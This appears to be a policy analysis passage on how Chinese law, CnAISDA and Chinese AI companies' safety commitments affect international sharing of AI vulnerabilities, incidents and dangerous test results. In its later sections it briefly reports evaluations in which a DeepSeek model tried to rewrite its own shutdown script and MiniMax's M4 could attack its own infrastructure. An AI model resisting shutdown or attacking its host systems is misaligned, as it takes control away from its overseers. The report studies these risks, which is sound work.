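This evidence comes largely from rules, membership lists and procurement records. It shows that the intelligence service can obtain such reports, which is enough to worry a foreign company, but it does not link any particular flaw reported on the ministry's platform to an attack. Microsoft judged in 2022, from less than a year of data, that the rules had probably contributed to greater use of previously unknown flaws by hacking groups based in China.

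The platform may well help defenders too. Cary and Del Rosso think security companies with access to the reports could detect attacks before a patch is ready, but they could not confirm how much access those companies have. Foreign suppliers seem to get little information in return. At least one that reported flaws in its own products said it received no reports of flaws that others had found in them.

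It is harder to show that the rules led Chinese researchers to report fewer flaws to foreign companies. The Atlantic Council found that the number of flaws Microsoft credited Chinese organisations with reporting fell from 59 in June 2020 to 11 in July, around the time the planned rules became public. Nearly all of the fall came from one company, Qihoo 360, which the United States had just added to its Entity List of foreign organisations to which exports need a licence. The Atlantic Council concluded that the listing was the main cause. It found no significant effect in the data from Apple and VMware. Unattributed reports to Microsoft rose for a time, so some researchers may have stopped taking public credit.

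The two-day rule also affects what foreign companies can safely send to China. Suppose Anthropic told Alibaba about a jailbreak that worked on both companies' models. If the jailbreak counted as a product flaw, Alibaba would have to report it to the ministry within two days, possibly before Anthropic had fixed its own model. Katie Moussouris, who runs the security company Luta Security, similarly warned in The Record's *Chinese government lays out new vulnerability disclosure rules* that the rule could give the Chinese government a "backdoor" into foreign programmes that accept reports from Chinese researchers. The deadline also applies to the Chinese subsidiaries of American groups, as Linklaters' *US China tech between an IT rock and a hard place* points out, and may conflict with American export rules.

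### Reporting incidents within hours

A second set of rules covers events that have already done harm. The Cyberspace Administration's national measures on reporting cybersecurity incidents took effect on 1 November 2025. They apply to anyone who builds or operates a network in China or provides services through one, which includes every company with an online AI product.

CBL Translations' *National Cybersecurity Incident Reporting Administrative Procedures* gives the full text of the rules in English. Most companies have four hours to report to the regulator's provincial office, while operators of critical infrastructure have one hour. The report describes what happened, the damage so far, the likely cause, and any leads on the attackers and the flaws they used. If a company does not yet know all of this, it can send the basic facts first and the rest within 24 hours. A full analysis, including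 lessons learned, is due within 30 days after the company resolves the incident. Penalties are heavier for late or false reports that lead to serious harm, and may be reduced for companies that took proper precautions and reported on time.

Lawyers disagree about how serious an incident must be before a company has to report it. Morgan Lewis' *China Issues New Cybersecurity Incident Reporting Framework* (2025) describes a threshold that an incident meets if, for example, it affects the personal information of more than a million people. Latham & Watkins' *China’s CAC Announces New Cybersecurity Incident Reporting Measures* argues that the deadlines apply to every incident within the definition. The text of the measures seems to support Morgan Lewis' reading, because companies must first grade an incident and then report it if it falls in the upper grades.

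To meet the definition, an incident must harm networks, systems or data and negatively affect the country, society or the economy. If attackers hijacked OpenClaw inside a bank and copied two million customers' records, the bank would have to report it. An agent that wiped a company's files by mistake could also qualify, because the definition covers software defects as well as attacks. Chinese regulators may therefore learn of some failures that FMF members have no arrangement for sharing.

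The measures do not cover near misses or alarming laboratory test results, because these do no harm. They apparently also do not cover a chatbot giving someone instructions for a weapon, since this damages no network or data. If a criminal uses a model to attack a hospital, the hospital must report the attack, and the model's developer may have nothing to report under the measures.

The measures are incident reporting in the sense the FMF uses. They do not forbid a company from telling other companies or foreigners about an incident. In answers to reporters, the regulator compared the measures with mandatory reporting in the United States, the European Union, Australia and India.

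### Data and state secrets

The evidence behind a finding can be harder to send abroad than the finding itself because it may contain personal information. A jailbreak may be a few lines of text, but the records showing who used it can include conversations, account names and internet addresses. According to the law firm Reed Smith, a company that sends personal information abroad generally has to notify the people concerned, get their consent, assess the risks and sign an agreement with the recipient. Larger transfers, such as those involving more than 10,000 people, and transfers of sensitive information also need a government security assessment, a filed standard contract or certification. Removing personal details would avoid most of these requirements when companies share vulnerabilities, but this would be harder when they share threats, because the details about the attacker are the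 useful part.

The Data Security Law of 2021 adds limits on data that matter to the state. The Network Data Security Regulation, in force since January 2025, helps to apply that law and grades data by their importance and by the damage a leak could do to national security, the public interest or individuals. Data that the authorities class as "important" need a security assessment before leaving the country. Most jailbreaks are unlikely to qualify, but a detailed record of how a model helped with a biological weapon might. Article 36 of the Data Security Law also forbids anyone in China to give data stored there to a foreign court or law enforcement agency without official approval. A Chinese company would therefore face a clearer legal barrier to sending findings to a foreign police force than to sending them to another developer.

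China's secrecy law is broad, but it does not make an ordinary company's test results secret by default, even if they are sensitive. The State Secrets Law, revised in 2024, defines a state secret as a matter that affects national security and interests, that the authorities have classified through a legal procedure, and that only a limited group may know for a set period. The risk that information is a state secret is greater for state-owned companies such as China Mobile, for work done with the military, and for anything a ministry has added to a finding or sent back to the company. Incidents that involve state secrets follow separate reporting rules.

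### What a Chinese developer could send abroad

| Finding | Duty to report under these rules | Sending it abroad |
|---|---|---|
| Unpublished flaw in another company's software | Likely, judging by the Log4j case | Only to the supplier of that software |
| Unpublished flaw in the developer's own software | Yes, within two days | Unclear |
| Unpublished jailbreak of the developer's own model | Unclear | Unclear |
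| Attack or malfunction that does serious harm | Yes, within hours | No general ban, but limits on personal data, secrets and unpublished flaws |
| Near miss that reveals no software flaw | No | Free, with the same limits on data and secrets |
| Dangerous ability found in a test | No | Free unless the authorities class the result as important data or a secret |
| Published warning, test method or general lesson | No | Free |

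Unfortunately, the law is least clear about sharing jailbreaks, which a foreign recipient can easily check. It leaves companies fairly free to send dangerous test results, but the recipient usually has no way to verify them. A developer could ask the industry ministry for its view in advance. This would remove much of the doubt, but it would also tell the ministry about the exchange.

Publishing a flaw is the safest way around the limit on foreign recipients, since the limit covers only undisclosed flaws. Public warnings also cross borders quickly. *Warning for OpenClaw Users* (2026), from Thailand's national response team, ThaiCERT, relayed CNCERT's alert about OpenClaw to the team's own users within six days. But whoever finds a flaw normally has to wait until the supplier has a fix before publishing, and may not release tools made for exploiting the flaw. Foreign companies that rely on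 publication would also get the information no earlier than attackers do.

### AI legislation in 2026

None of the 2026 changes has clearly settled these questions. An amended Cybersecurity Law took effect on 1 January with a new article on AI. Xinhua's *China approves amendment to Cybersecurity Law highlighting safe AI development* (2025) describes the article as a framework for AI safety and development whose priorities include more support for basic research. In May, three government bodies issued guidelines on AI agents that stress safety and control as well as wider use, according to DLA Piper's *Artificial Intelligence in China*.

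China still has no comprehensive AI law and instead regulates particular technologies and uses, according to The Legal 500's *Topics and Regulatory Trends in China’s AI Governance*. That could change, as in May the State Council, China's cabinet, included faster work on a comprehensive AI law in its agenda for the year, according to MLex's *China State Council puts AI, cybersecurity legislation on 2026 agenda* (2026). The five-year plan published in March also calls for a risk management system covering the whole life of an AI system, including safety monitoring and emergency response, as The Star's *China’s five-year plan emphasises ‘orderly’ AI development amid global tech volatility* (2026) reported.

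Concordia AI describes proposals for such a law from legal scholars at the Chinese Academy of Social Sciences. Developers would have to monitor and assess extreme risks, including loss of control, and have systems for early warning and emergency response. The rules would apply to agents as well as to the models underneath. If lawmakers adopted something similar, developers could be required for the first time to report near misses and dangerous test results. That would give the government more findings to share with foreign counterparts, but could make companies more reluctant to write down what they find.

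Technical standards may change sooner than the law. In March, the main Chinese standards committee for AI safety set up a working group whose vice-chairs include officials from CNCERT and CAICT. Its chair, Zhou Bowen of the Shanghai AI Lab, has proposed exploring ways for countries to recognise each other's evaluation results. Mutual recognition would help most with dangerous test results, because a foreign developer would have more reason to believe a result if it knew and accepted the test method.

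## The China AI Safety and Development Association

Zhou's laboratory and CAICT also belong to the China AI Safety and Development Association (CnAISDA), which represents China in dealings with foreign AI safety institutes, government-backed bodies that study and test the risks of advanced AI. Britain and the United States announced the first two institutes in November 2023, and ten jurisdictions had one by early 2025. A Western institute that wanted to compare test results with China would probably start with CnAISDA. It would be less likely to learn about incidents at Chinese companies there, because the association's published member list includes no commercial developers.

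### The launch in Paris

CnAISDA held its launch event on 11 February 2025, on the sidelines of the AI Action Summit in Paris. Xue Lan, who heads Tsinghua University's Institute for AI International Governance, chaired the event and introduced the association as China's equivalent of an AI safety institute. Xue's institute helped organise the launch and lists the FMF among the participants in its account, *“China AI Development and Safety Association” Successfully Hosted an Official Side Event* (2025). The two bodies have therefore met at least once, though nothing in the account suggests that they discussed exchanging findings.

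The idea was more than a year old by then. *How Some of China's Top AI Thinkers Built Their Own AI Safety Institute* (Singer, Elmgren and Guest, 2025), which draws on dozens of interviews, traces it to the 2023 summit at Bletchley Park. Britain and the United States announced their institutes there, and some of China's leading AI thinkers wanted a counterpart. During 2024 several groups seemed to compete for the role, and new institutes opened in Beijing and Shanghai. That September, Zeng Yi of the Chinese Academy of Sciences showed a slide at the United Nations that mentioned a national research network much like a safety institute, but there was no official announcement for months.

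At the Paris event, CnAISDA shared a document with six proposals for international cooperation. The first would give the United Nations the central role in AI governance, with safety institutes leading discussion of common risks and sharing good practice. It also states that the world should keep track of the most advanced systems and be able to stop dangerous models from spreading, which would require developers to reveal a great deal. Another proposal is to set "early warning thresholds" for systems that could cause a catastrophe.

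Only the fourth proposal uses the term "information sharing". Under it, research institutions, companies and governments would share information on safety standards, regulations and technical research. It does not list incidents or near misses, although "technical research", read broadly, could perhaps include dangerous test results.

### Eight research institutions

Shortly before the launch, DigiChina's *What do we know about China's new AI safety institute?* (2025) found eight institutions on the association's website. Two are universities, Tsinghua and Peking. Four are research institutes: the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence (BAAI), the Shanghai AI Lab, the Shanghai Qi Zhi Institute and the Institute of Automation of the Chinese Academy of Sciences. The other two, CAICT and the China Center for Information Industry Development (CCID), work under the industry ministry. The institutes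 that had opened in Beijing and Shanghai the year before were not listed.

Unlike the other members, CCID has little connection with AI. Singer and colleagues suggest that it may provide administrative support, as it does for bodies such as the China Semiconductor Industry Association, or represent industry's interests among members who care more about safety.

The website named ten experts but no director. The association seems to be centred on Tsinghua, whose address and phone number it uses. Its best-known scientist is Andrew Yao, a Tsinghua professor and China's only winner of the Turing Award, the highest prize in computing. In 2024 Yao told a Shanghai conference that advanced AI amounted to a new species, and that people would "be eliminated" if they did nothing about it. Xue advises the State Council. Fu Ying, a former vice minister of foreign affairs, has been the main public spokesperson,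 although the website did not list her in June 2025. Zeng, Zhou and Wei Kai of CAICT are also leaders.

The association's Chinese name literally means "China AI Development and Safety Research Network", and Fu called it a "network" when she wrote about it in English. That word suits a group of eight institutions that keep their own staff and identities. According to Singer and colleagues, the English name may use "association" to avoid confusion with the International Network of AI Safety Institutes. They also note that "safety" comes before "development" in the English name and after it in the Chinese one, which may reflect what each audience wants to hear. The Chinese word for safety, *anquan*, also means security, so the Chinese name covers a wider range of concerns than the English one.

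### Government backing and missing resources

CnAISDA's leaders said from the start that it had government support, but for several months no serving official confirmed this in public. Concordia AI's *Special Edition* (2025) describes a statement by Huo Fupeng, at a meeting the association hosted in Shanghai in July 2025, as the first such confirmation. Huo runs a centre under the National Development and Reform Commission, China's economic planning agency. Singer and colleagues had named the commission as a possible sponsor in June 2025, and Huo's appearance makes that guess more plausible. The government has not said who, if anyone, gives CnAISDA instructions.

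Support of this kind requires little from the government. It brought existing institutions together, which let it avoid choosing among those that had wanted to become China's safety institute, and it did not have to create a regulator that might slow Chinese developers. Canada and France also built their institutes partly from existing organisations.

This design left the association with few resources of its own. In October 2025, Elmgren and colleagues found that it had no dedicated staff, no budget and no website in Chinese. It also had no testing programme, though some of its members test models. Britain's institute, by comparison, started with £50 million a year and has more than 100 full-time staff.

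The association seems to have kept this structure in 2026. In July it organised a private discussion in Shanghai on AI safety and critical infrastructure. *Closed-Door Evening Dialogue on “Frontier AI Safety and Critical Infrastructure”* (2026), from Tsinghua's Institute for AI International Governance, lists the same eight institutions as founders and describes CnAISDA as a "collaborative network". It doesn't mention a director, staff or budget.

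However, its work has become somewhat more technical. At the July meeting, Yao presented the Tsinghua team's progress on automating safety tests, and a researcher from the Shanghai AI Lab presented a scale for grading how well organisations manage AI safety. CnAISDA said it would continue to advance research on evaluating frontier AI and promote safety standards. Its members did all the research presented, so CnAISDA may be coordinating their work more than adding new capacity.

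China also has a newer organisation for AI diplomacy, the World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization. Caixin Global's *China launches Shanghai-based AI governance body with 29 founding nations* (2026) reports that it launched in July, with founding members including Russia, Brazil and Indonesia. Its members are governments, whereas CnAISDA's are research institutions. When China proposed the organisation in 2025, its announced aims were cooperation on innovation, wider access to AI and coordinated governance. CnAISDA therefore still has the more specialised role of dealing with foreign safety institutes, but it is no longer the obvious channel for China's AI diplomacy.

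### The July 2025 commitments framework

CnAISDA's most concrete product is the *China Artificial Intelligence Security and Safety Commitments Framework* (2025), a set of commitments for Chinese AI companies. Yu Xiaohui of CAICT and representatives of Tsinghua, the Shanghai AI Lab and CCID released it at the Shanghai meeting on 26 July 2025. It builds on the AIIA's commitments of December 2024, and CAICT led the work on both. Concordia AI found the first five commitments unchanged. The sixth is different and the seventh is new.

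The sixth commitment in the 2024 version was mainly to research frontier safety and publish the results. The new version adds a promise to assess how people could abuse AI systems in "frontier fields", which it does not define, and to prevent such abuse in high-risk situations. At the same meeting, Yu warned that advanced AI could help people misuse chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear materials, so the drafters probably had these risks in mind, among others. The new version also drops references to AI agents and robots. Like the 2024 text, it sets no thresholds for severe risks.

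Under the seventh commitment, companies take part in international discussions of AI safety and help exchange what they have learned about finding, assessing and reducing risks. In the Chinese version, which is slightly more direct, companies "share" this experience. The commitment also covers public education and training in AI skills.

This is the first promise in either Chinese text to exchange anything with others outside ordinary publication, but it requires much less than FMF members agreed to. Suppose a developer finds a jailbreak that gets its model to help with a cyberattack. The developer could satisfy the seventh commitment by explaining to foreign colleagues how its testers look for such jailbreaks, while keeping the jailbreak itself secret. Sending an engineer to a conference would probably also be enough. The framework names no recipients, sets up no confidential channel, and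 has no rules on what recipients may do with the material.

The commitment to dialogue with the rest of the world is also unusual because Chinese companies had no mechanism for sharing such information among themselves, as CAICT acknowledged six months later. Chinese industry has not yet collected common lessons, so it would have difficulty passing them on.

### Whether DeepSeek declined to sign

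The documents do not support the conclusion that DeepSeek refused to sign a second round of commitments, though readers could easily infer this from Elmgren and colleagues' remark that the company was missing from that round.

CnAISDA's members, which are research institutions, launched the framework, according to its preamble. The framework has no list of companies at the end. In the statement published with it, CAICT promised to work with "signing companies" to put the framework into practice, but did not name them or specify which version they had signed.

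According to Concordia AI, a website that CAICT and the AIIA launched that month showed five new signatories: the phone makers Honor and Vivo, the telecommunications equipment maker ZTE, and the security companies Sangfor and Qi An-Xin. They joined the original 17, which included DeepSeek, for a total of 22. The total was still 22 in CAICT's report of January 2026, so Moonshot AI, Baichuan and ModelBest had probably not joined by then.

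It is unclear whether the 22 companies signed the old text or the new one. Concordia AI lists the newcomers among the changes in the updated version, which suggests the companies signed the new one. However, the website's examples of good practice covered six commitments and the new text has seven, so the old text seems more likely. If so, there was no second round of signing for DeepSeek to miss. If the 22 signed the new text, DeepSeek was presumably one of them, since the newcomers joined the original group.

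The research institutions probably issued the framework without asking companies to sign it separately at the launch. DeepSeek may have turned down a private invitation, but there is no public evidence of one. If companies signed only the 2024 text, no Chinese developer has yet made the framework's seventh commitment, which is to share its experience.

### Which findings CnAISDA's members hold

CnAISDA is much more like an AI safety institute than like the FMF. Its members study models that other organisations build, and some test these models for dangerous abilities.

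The Shanghai AI Lab provides the best example. In July 2025 it published a framework for managing severe risks, written with Concordia AI. The framework covers cyberattacks, biological and chemical risks, manipulation of people, deception by models, models that copy themselves, and uncontrolled AI research. It sets red lines that a model should never cross, and indicators that give earlier warning. The two organisations then tested 18 advanced models against them and published a long technical report.

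CAICT is another source, though its benchmark results usually leave out the models' names. ChinAI's *CAICT launches 2026 AI Safety Evaluations* reports that CAICT has invited Chinese companies to register for a first batch of assessments this year. CAICT probably knows more about individual companies' models than it publishes.

Testing shows these institutions much of what a model can do but little of what has happened to the company that runs it. The table applies this distinction to the three categories of information that FMF members share.

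| FMF category | What a CnAISDA member could find by testing | What it would need a developer to disclose |
|---|---|---|
| Vulnerabilities | Jailbreaks that work on a model it can use | Flaws in the company's own systems, and jailbreaks found in users' conversations |
| Threats | Very little | Who attacked the company, how they got in and what traces they left |
| Capabilities of concern | Dangerous abilities of models that are public or that a company submits | Results for models the company keeps to itself |

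A few members also build models. The Shanghai AI Lab, for instance, has made SafeWork-R1, a reasoning model, to study safety training. The lab must have some findings of its own from that work. But a research model is unlikely to attract nearly as many users or attackers as a commercial chatbot, so it offers little insight into misuse.

Chinese law restricts sharing dangerous-capability results, which CnAISDA's members do have, much less than it restricts sharing unpublished software flaws. Safety institutes also work mostly with test results.

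The association's members also have an advantage over companies in earning trust, because they can test the many leading Chinese models that are free to download, and whoever receives the results can repeat the tests. The Shanghai AI Lab also ran its tests with Inspect, software that Britain's institute developed for evaluating models, so British researchers who doubted a result could in principle run the same test on the same model. Yao similarly argued at the July 2026 meeting that open methods and reproducible evaluations build trust.

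### Contacts with foreign institutes

The International Network of AI Safety Institutes began in San Francisco in November 2024 with ten members, including Britain, the United States, Japan, Singapore and the European Union. Individual Chinese experts attended some of the meetings, but China was not a member. DigiChina thought this was at least partly because China had no such institute.

Creating CnAISDA has not brought China into the international network of AI safety institutes. In December 2025 the network became the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, with Britain as coordinator (UK government, *Efforts to share best practices on AI measurement and evaluations driven forward*). The UK AI Security Institute (2026) still lists only the original ten members. Members met in Seoul this year to discuss the science of evaluation, the area in which CnAISDA's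 members have the most to offer. It is not clear whether CnAISDA has ever applied to join or whether existing members would accept it.

Contact outside the network has been easier. Singapore worked with BAAI on red-teaming before CnAISDA existed, and Britain's institute had also approached Chinese organisations. The July 2026 discussion drew more than 70 people, including delegates from Britain, the Netherlands, the United States, Singapore, South Korea and India, and science officials from foreign embassies. The organisers do not say whether staff of any foreign safety institute attended. A closed meeting of that size can help people get to know each other, but it is too large for sharing confidential findings.

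Dealing with the association may also be awkward for Americans because BAAI has been on the US Entity List since March 2025.

Some of the most useful contacts belong to individuals. Yao helped found the International Dialogues on AI Safety, in which senior scientists from China and the West have met since 2023. At their London meeting in April 2026, they called for countries to cooperate against AI-enabled cyberattacks and the misuse of biology. Their statement warned that groups with limited technical skill could gain some state-level cyberattack capabilities within a year, according to Tsinghua AIR's *Yoshua Bengio、姚期智、张亚勤* (2026). Fu's centre at Tsinghua has held talks on AI with the Brookings Institution, an American think tank, since October 2019, according to *Development, Application, and Governance of Artificial Intelligence in China and the U.S* (2026) from Tsinghua's Center for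 International Security and Strategy. Both channels are older than CnAISDA and do not depend on it.

### An official door with little behind it?

The case for taking CnAISDA seriously rests on its authority and its leaders' access to senior officials. Elmgren and colleagues call it an authoritative formal channel for engaging China on AI safety. A foreign institute no longer has to guess which of several rival Chinese bodies to approach, and its government can be fairly confident that Beijing approves of the conversation. In April 2025 the Politburo, the Communist Party's top decision-making body, held a study session on AI whose official summary called for systems for monitoring, risk warning and emergency response. Singer and colleagues take such language as a sign that the CnAISDA group may be influencing the leadership, though other advisers could have had the same effect.

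Sceptics can argue that foreigners could already talk to most of these people, and that the association has given them little new to talk about. Its public record consists mostly of meetings, speeches and a framework that companies may not have signed. Singer and colleagues suspect that the government backs the association mainly because China wants a place in international discussions. The government still cares more about spreading AI through the economy, and the association has no budget and so little power to demand anything from developers.

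The sceptics are closer to the truth about incidents. A company like Anthropic that wanted to warn Chinese developers about an attack would gain little by going through eight research institutions, and CnAISDA has no known power to obtain a similar warning from DeepSeek. CAICT has the necessary contacts with companies, but it has them through its own testing work and the AIIA, not through CnAISDA.

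The association looks more promising as a counterpart for safety institutes. An institute in Singapore or Britain could agree with the Shanghai AI Lab to run the same tests on the same downloadable model and compare results privately before publishing. This would not require a developer's secrets or a seat in the international network. It would also show whether CnAISDA can arrange an exchange of findings as well as a meeting.

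## The Chinese companies that signed the Seoul commitments

CnAISDA cannot speak for Chinese developers, but three of them, Zhipu AI (now Z.ai), MiniMax and 01.AI, have signed the Seoul commitments, as have Anthropic, Google and OpenAI. All three also signed the AIIA's text. A foreign signatory of the Seoul commitments could in principle write to any of the three directly and cite those commitments. How much that would achieve depends on what the commitments require and whether the Chinese signatories have kept them.

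### Frameworks and thresholds

The central promise is to publish a safety framework, a policy stating which model capabilities a company treats as dangerous and what it will do when a model reaches them. Under the text reproduced in AGORA's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), companies were to publish their frameworks by the next summit, which was held in France in February 2025.

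The commitments are most detailed about risk thresholds. Each company promises to define the point at which a model's severe risks would be intolerable unless reduced. It also promises to explain how it chose that threshold, give specific examples, and monitor how close its models are to it. It must decide beforehand what it will do if a model reaches the threshold, and in the extreme case it promises not to develop or deploy the model at all. For example, a company that set its threshold at a model able to guide a beginner through making a biological weapon would have to test for that ability, describe the safeguards that would reduce the risk, and hold the model back if they failed.

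The commitments cover only "frontier" models, defined as those that match or exceed the most advanced ones. Under this definition, a company that trails the leaders could argue that it has no obligations yet. That argument would be weak, because the company chose to sign a text with a fixed deadline.

The commitments are voluntary. The text sets up no secretariat or penalties and assigns no one to check whether a framework exists.

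### What the text requires companies to share

Only two passages deal directly with sharing. In a list of current best practices, the signatories affirm that they will "work toward information sharing", without specifying what information, with whom or by when. A company could therefore claim to have done this after attending one meeting on the subject.

The other passage is in Commitment VII, under which companies publish how they are carrying out their promises. They may leave out details that would increase risk or reveal sensitive commercial information to a degree disproportionate to the public benefit, but they "should still share" these with "trusted actors, including their respective home governments or appointed body, as appropriate". The details concern risk assessments, thresholds and safeguards, so they could well include a dangerous test result. A jailbreak or an attempted break-in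 fits less well, and the word "incident" does not appear in the text.

The text defines a home government as that of the country where the company has its headquarters, which is the United States for OpenAI and China for Z.ai. Both companies could therefore keep this promise in full without any information passing between the two countries. The text does not define trusted actors, and its list of them is open-ended, so a foreign competitor could be one, but each company decides that for itself. The passage also uses "should", where most of the text uses "will".

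Signatories also promise to encourage third parties to find and report problems and vulnerabilities in their systems. This may be more useful across borders than either of the previous two items. An American researcher who found a jailbreak in a MiniMax model could cite the promise when reporting it to the company. Information would flow only from the researcher to MiniMax, and China's two-day reporting rule might then require MiniMax to pass the finding to the industry ministry.

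All six FMF members signed the Seoul commitments, yet ten months later they still needed a separate agreement to exchange findings. This is good evidence that the commitments themselves create no channel between companies. Signatories outside the FMF, including all three Chinese companies, got nothing comparable to that agreement from signing.

### Who signed from China

Zhipu was the only Chinese company among the 16 that signed in May 2024. The UK government's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024) records that more organisations joined on 7 February 2025. MLex (2025) identified them as MiniMax, 01.AI, the chip designer Nvidia and the Californian start-up Magic AI, which brought the total to 20. The newcomers' frameworks were due by the French summit, which began three days later.

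Zhipu, which is on the US Entity List, has backing from Alibaba companies, Tencent and Xiaomi. MiniMax, which Alibaba and Tencent also back, makes multimodal models and role-playing chatbots. Kai-Fu Lee, a former Google and Microsoft executive, founded 01.AI, which specialises in open-source models.

Alibaba, Baidu, DeepSeek, Huawei and Tencent signed the AIIA's commitments but were not on the Seoul list after the February 2025 additions. An exchange limited to Seoul signatories would therefore leave out most of China's largest developers.

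### No published frameworks by mid-2026

In October 2025, eight months after the deadline, Elmgren and colleagues wrote that none of the Chinese signatories had fulfilled the commitments, and called compliance elsewhere "patchy". They did not discuss the companies individually, so their account doesn't show how much progress each had made.

The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), published in July, examines one of them more closely. The institute is a non-profit that works to reduce large-scale risks from technology, especially AI. It collected evidence on nine companies up to 3 June 2026, from public documents and a survey that five of the companies answered. Seven experts graded each company in six areas, using 37 indicators and an absolute standard, and the institute averaged their grades. The panel included Stuart Russell of the University of California, Berkeley, and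 Zeng Yi, one of CnAISDA's leaders.

Z.ai received a D- overall, down from a D the previous winter. It had not published a safety framework, but the institute found it more transparent than other Chinese companies and credited it with some meaningful arrangements for responding to incidents. Z.ai was the only Chinese company to answer the survey.

The index is an imperfect measure of compliance with the Seoul commitments, which are only one of its 37 indicators. Its "information sharing" category mostly measures openness towards the public, not confidential exchange. Two of the ten indicators in that category are whether a company answered the institute's own survey and whether it endorsed a 2025 statement on superintelligence. The institute also uses the same words to explain the ratings of Z.ai, Alibaba and DeepSeek, attributing them largely to Chinese regulation and not to the companies'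 own leadership on safety. The shared wording suggests that the panel had limited evidence for distinguishing between the three. But the index is probably reliable up to June on whether a company has published a framework, because that is a simple factual question. Z.ai could have published one since.

The institute did not grade MiniMax or 01.AI. The October 2025 verdict remains the main evidence on 01.AI, whose position in late 2026 is unclear.

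Commercial caution may explain some of the silence. In September 2025 DIGITIMES reported that Chinese companies tend to avoid publicising risks because models that seem risky struggle to win acceptance from regulators and investors. A safety framework is awkward for such a company because it has to describe how the company's own product could pose intolerable risks.

### MiniMax's limits on its M4 model

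By the end of 2026 MiniMax was talking about risk much more openly. In early December it launched M4, which it says is at the frontier of Chinese and open-source models. That claim makes it harder for the company to argue that its models are too weak for the Seoul commitments to apply.

MiniMax restricted some of M4's capabilities in the public version and said it would offer them separately to a limited set of "compliant domestic research institutions", according to Ma's *Chinese AI firms strengthen security measures, including delaying release of parameters* (2026) in the state-run Global Times. In testing, the company had found that the model could, among other things, attack its own infrastructure. According to TrustList's directory entry *MiniMax M4* (2026), the restrictions concern cybersecurity, and MiniMax will release the model's weights only after internal and third-party safety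 evaluations, which it hopes to finish within weeks. Customers can already use M4 through MiniMax's servers.

MiniMax has been stricter with another model, which it used to find attacks on experimental encryption schemes. In November it published the results with papers and code (TechNode's *MiniMax publishes AI-discovered cryptographic attacks with papers and code* (2026)). It kept the model internal, although CoinLab's *MiniMax weakens M4 cyber skills, keeps cipher-cracking MIM internal* (2026) reports that qualified researchers can request access by email.

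MiniMax's restrictions on M4 are real, and withholding a model's weights until outsiders have tested it is in the spirit of the Seoul commitments, but the restrictions fall short of a safety framework. A framework would specify in advance which results would stop a release. The accounts of M4 describe only what MiniMax decided about one model, so outsiders cannot tell from them whether the company would have kept the weights of a somewhat more dangerous M4 private, or whether it will apply the same restrictions to its next model.

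The word "domestic" in Ma's account matters most for an exchange with the West. If the account is exact, Britain's AI Security Institute could not get the restricted version of M4, however qualified its staff. MiniMax could defend this under the Seoul text, since a company's trusted actors may all be in its own country. TrustList and CoinLab mention approved or vetted institutions without specifying their nationality, so the rule may be looser in practice.

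Companies also have a commercial reason to announce that a model is too capable to release in full, since the announcement advertises the model. The restrictions may still be sincere, but this incentive suggests that MiniMax will find it easier to publicise dangers that make its models look capable than failures that embarrass the company.

### DeepSeek's policy, published without a Seoul signature

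On 3 December 2026 DeepSeek, which signed only the AIIA's text, published a 12-page summary of its policy on systemic risks. The policy covers cyberattacks, chemical and biological risks, harmful manipulation, and loss of control over AI.

ChinaTechNews' *DeepSeek Isn't Ditching Open-Source AI* (2026) explains that offering a model on DeepSeek's own servers and releasing its weights now need separate approvals. Before releasing weights, the company has to test the model in all four risk areas without its server-side safeguards, because users who download the model do not get them.

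A test Concordia AI published about a week earlier illustrates the difference. A DeepSeek model tried to rewrite the script meant to shut it down in 40% of cases without the provider's safeguards and in 12% with them.

DeepSeek's AI risk management policy sorts unreleased models into three tiers, separately for each risk area. *DeepSeek发布AI风险管理政策，最强模型开源将面临更严审核* (刘, 2026), published in the Chinese business outlet Yicai, describes the tiers.

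| Tier | Capability in the risk area | Condition for releasing the weights |
|---|---|---|
| L1 | Below the strongest downloadable model | Passing the applicable safety tests |
| L2 | Equal to or above the strongest downloadable model, but below the leading models available only through controlled services | Further analysis against red lines, strict safeguards and approval by DeepSeek's ethics committee |
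| L3 | Equal to or above those leading models | The same approval, and a sufficient margin between the remaining risk and the red line, which DeepSeek records internally |

The ethics committee has at least seven members, drawn from management, safety, legal, policy, product and other teams, and can invite outside experts. If the remaining risk is unacceptable, DeepSeek can pause the release, switch to another version of the model or remove the dangerous capability, according to 凤凰网科技's *DeepSeek披露AI系统性风险管理政策，设模型开源红线* (2026).

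The weakness of the tiers is that they depend on what other companies have released. If a competitor put a more dangerous model online for download, a DeepSeek model that had needed the committee's approval could drop to L1 without becoming any safer. This has some logic, because releasing a model adds less risk when people can already download something worse. But under the Seoul approach, a company decides what level of risk is intolerable. The red lines are closer to that idea. DeepSeek refers readers to a framework by Concordia AI and the Shanghai AI Lab for them, so foreign readers can look up the categories, but they cannot check the safety margin because DeepSeek keeps the record of it.

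Even so, the policy contains much of what the Seoul signatories agreed to, and more than the AIIA's commitments required of DeepSeek. In July the Future of Life Institute had given the company an F for safety frameworks because it had none. Five months later it had published a policy with tiers, red lines and a committee that could refuse a release. Whether a Chinese company signed the Seoul commitments is evidently a poor guide to whether it has written rules that a foreign partner could read.

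### How Western signatories compare

Seven of the nine companies in the Future of Life Institute's index signed the Seoul commitments. Its grades are based on evidence up to June 2026, so they don't cover DeepSeek's policy or M4, which came later.

| Company | Signed at Seoul | Overall | Safety frameworks | Information sharing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Yes | C+ | B- | B+ |
| OpenAI | Yes | C | C+ | B- |
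| Google DeepMind | Yes (as Google) | C | C | B- |
| Meta | Yes | D+ | C- | D+ |
| Z.ai | Yes | D- | D- | D |
| Alibaba Cloud | No | D- | D- | D |
| xAI | Yes | F | D | D |
| DeepSeek | No | F | F | D- |
| Mistral | Yes | F | F | D- |

The four top-scoring companies, all large American developers, are well ahead of every Chinese company and have published frameworks. But Zhipu (Z.ai) scored higher overall than Mistral and xAI. Mistral, a French company that signed on the same day as Zhipu, finished last, and the Future of Life Institute was still urging it to publish a full framework. xAI has a framework, but the institute found no procedure connecting its thresholds to decisions about releasing a model. Alibaba, which never signed, scored almost the same as Zhipu.

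According to the institute, the leading signatories (Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta) have also weakened or dropped their published pledges to pause on their own if a model approached a red line. Some now make a pause depend on what competitors do. The Seoul text has no exception for competitors' actions, but it lets companies change their approach if they publicly explain why. The changes may therefore comply with the wording, but they weaken the promise that would have burdened the companies most.

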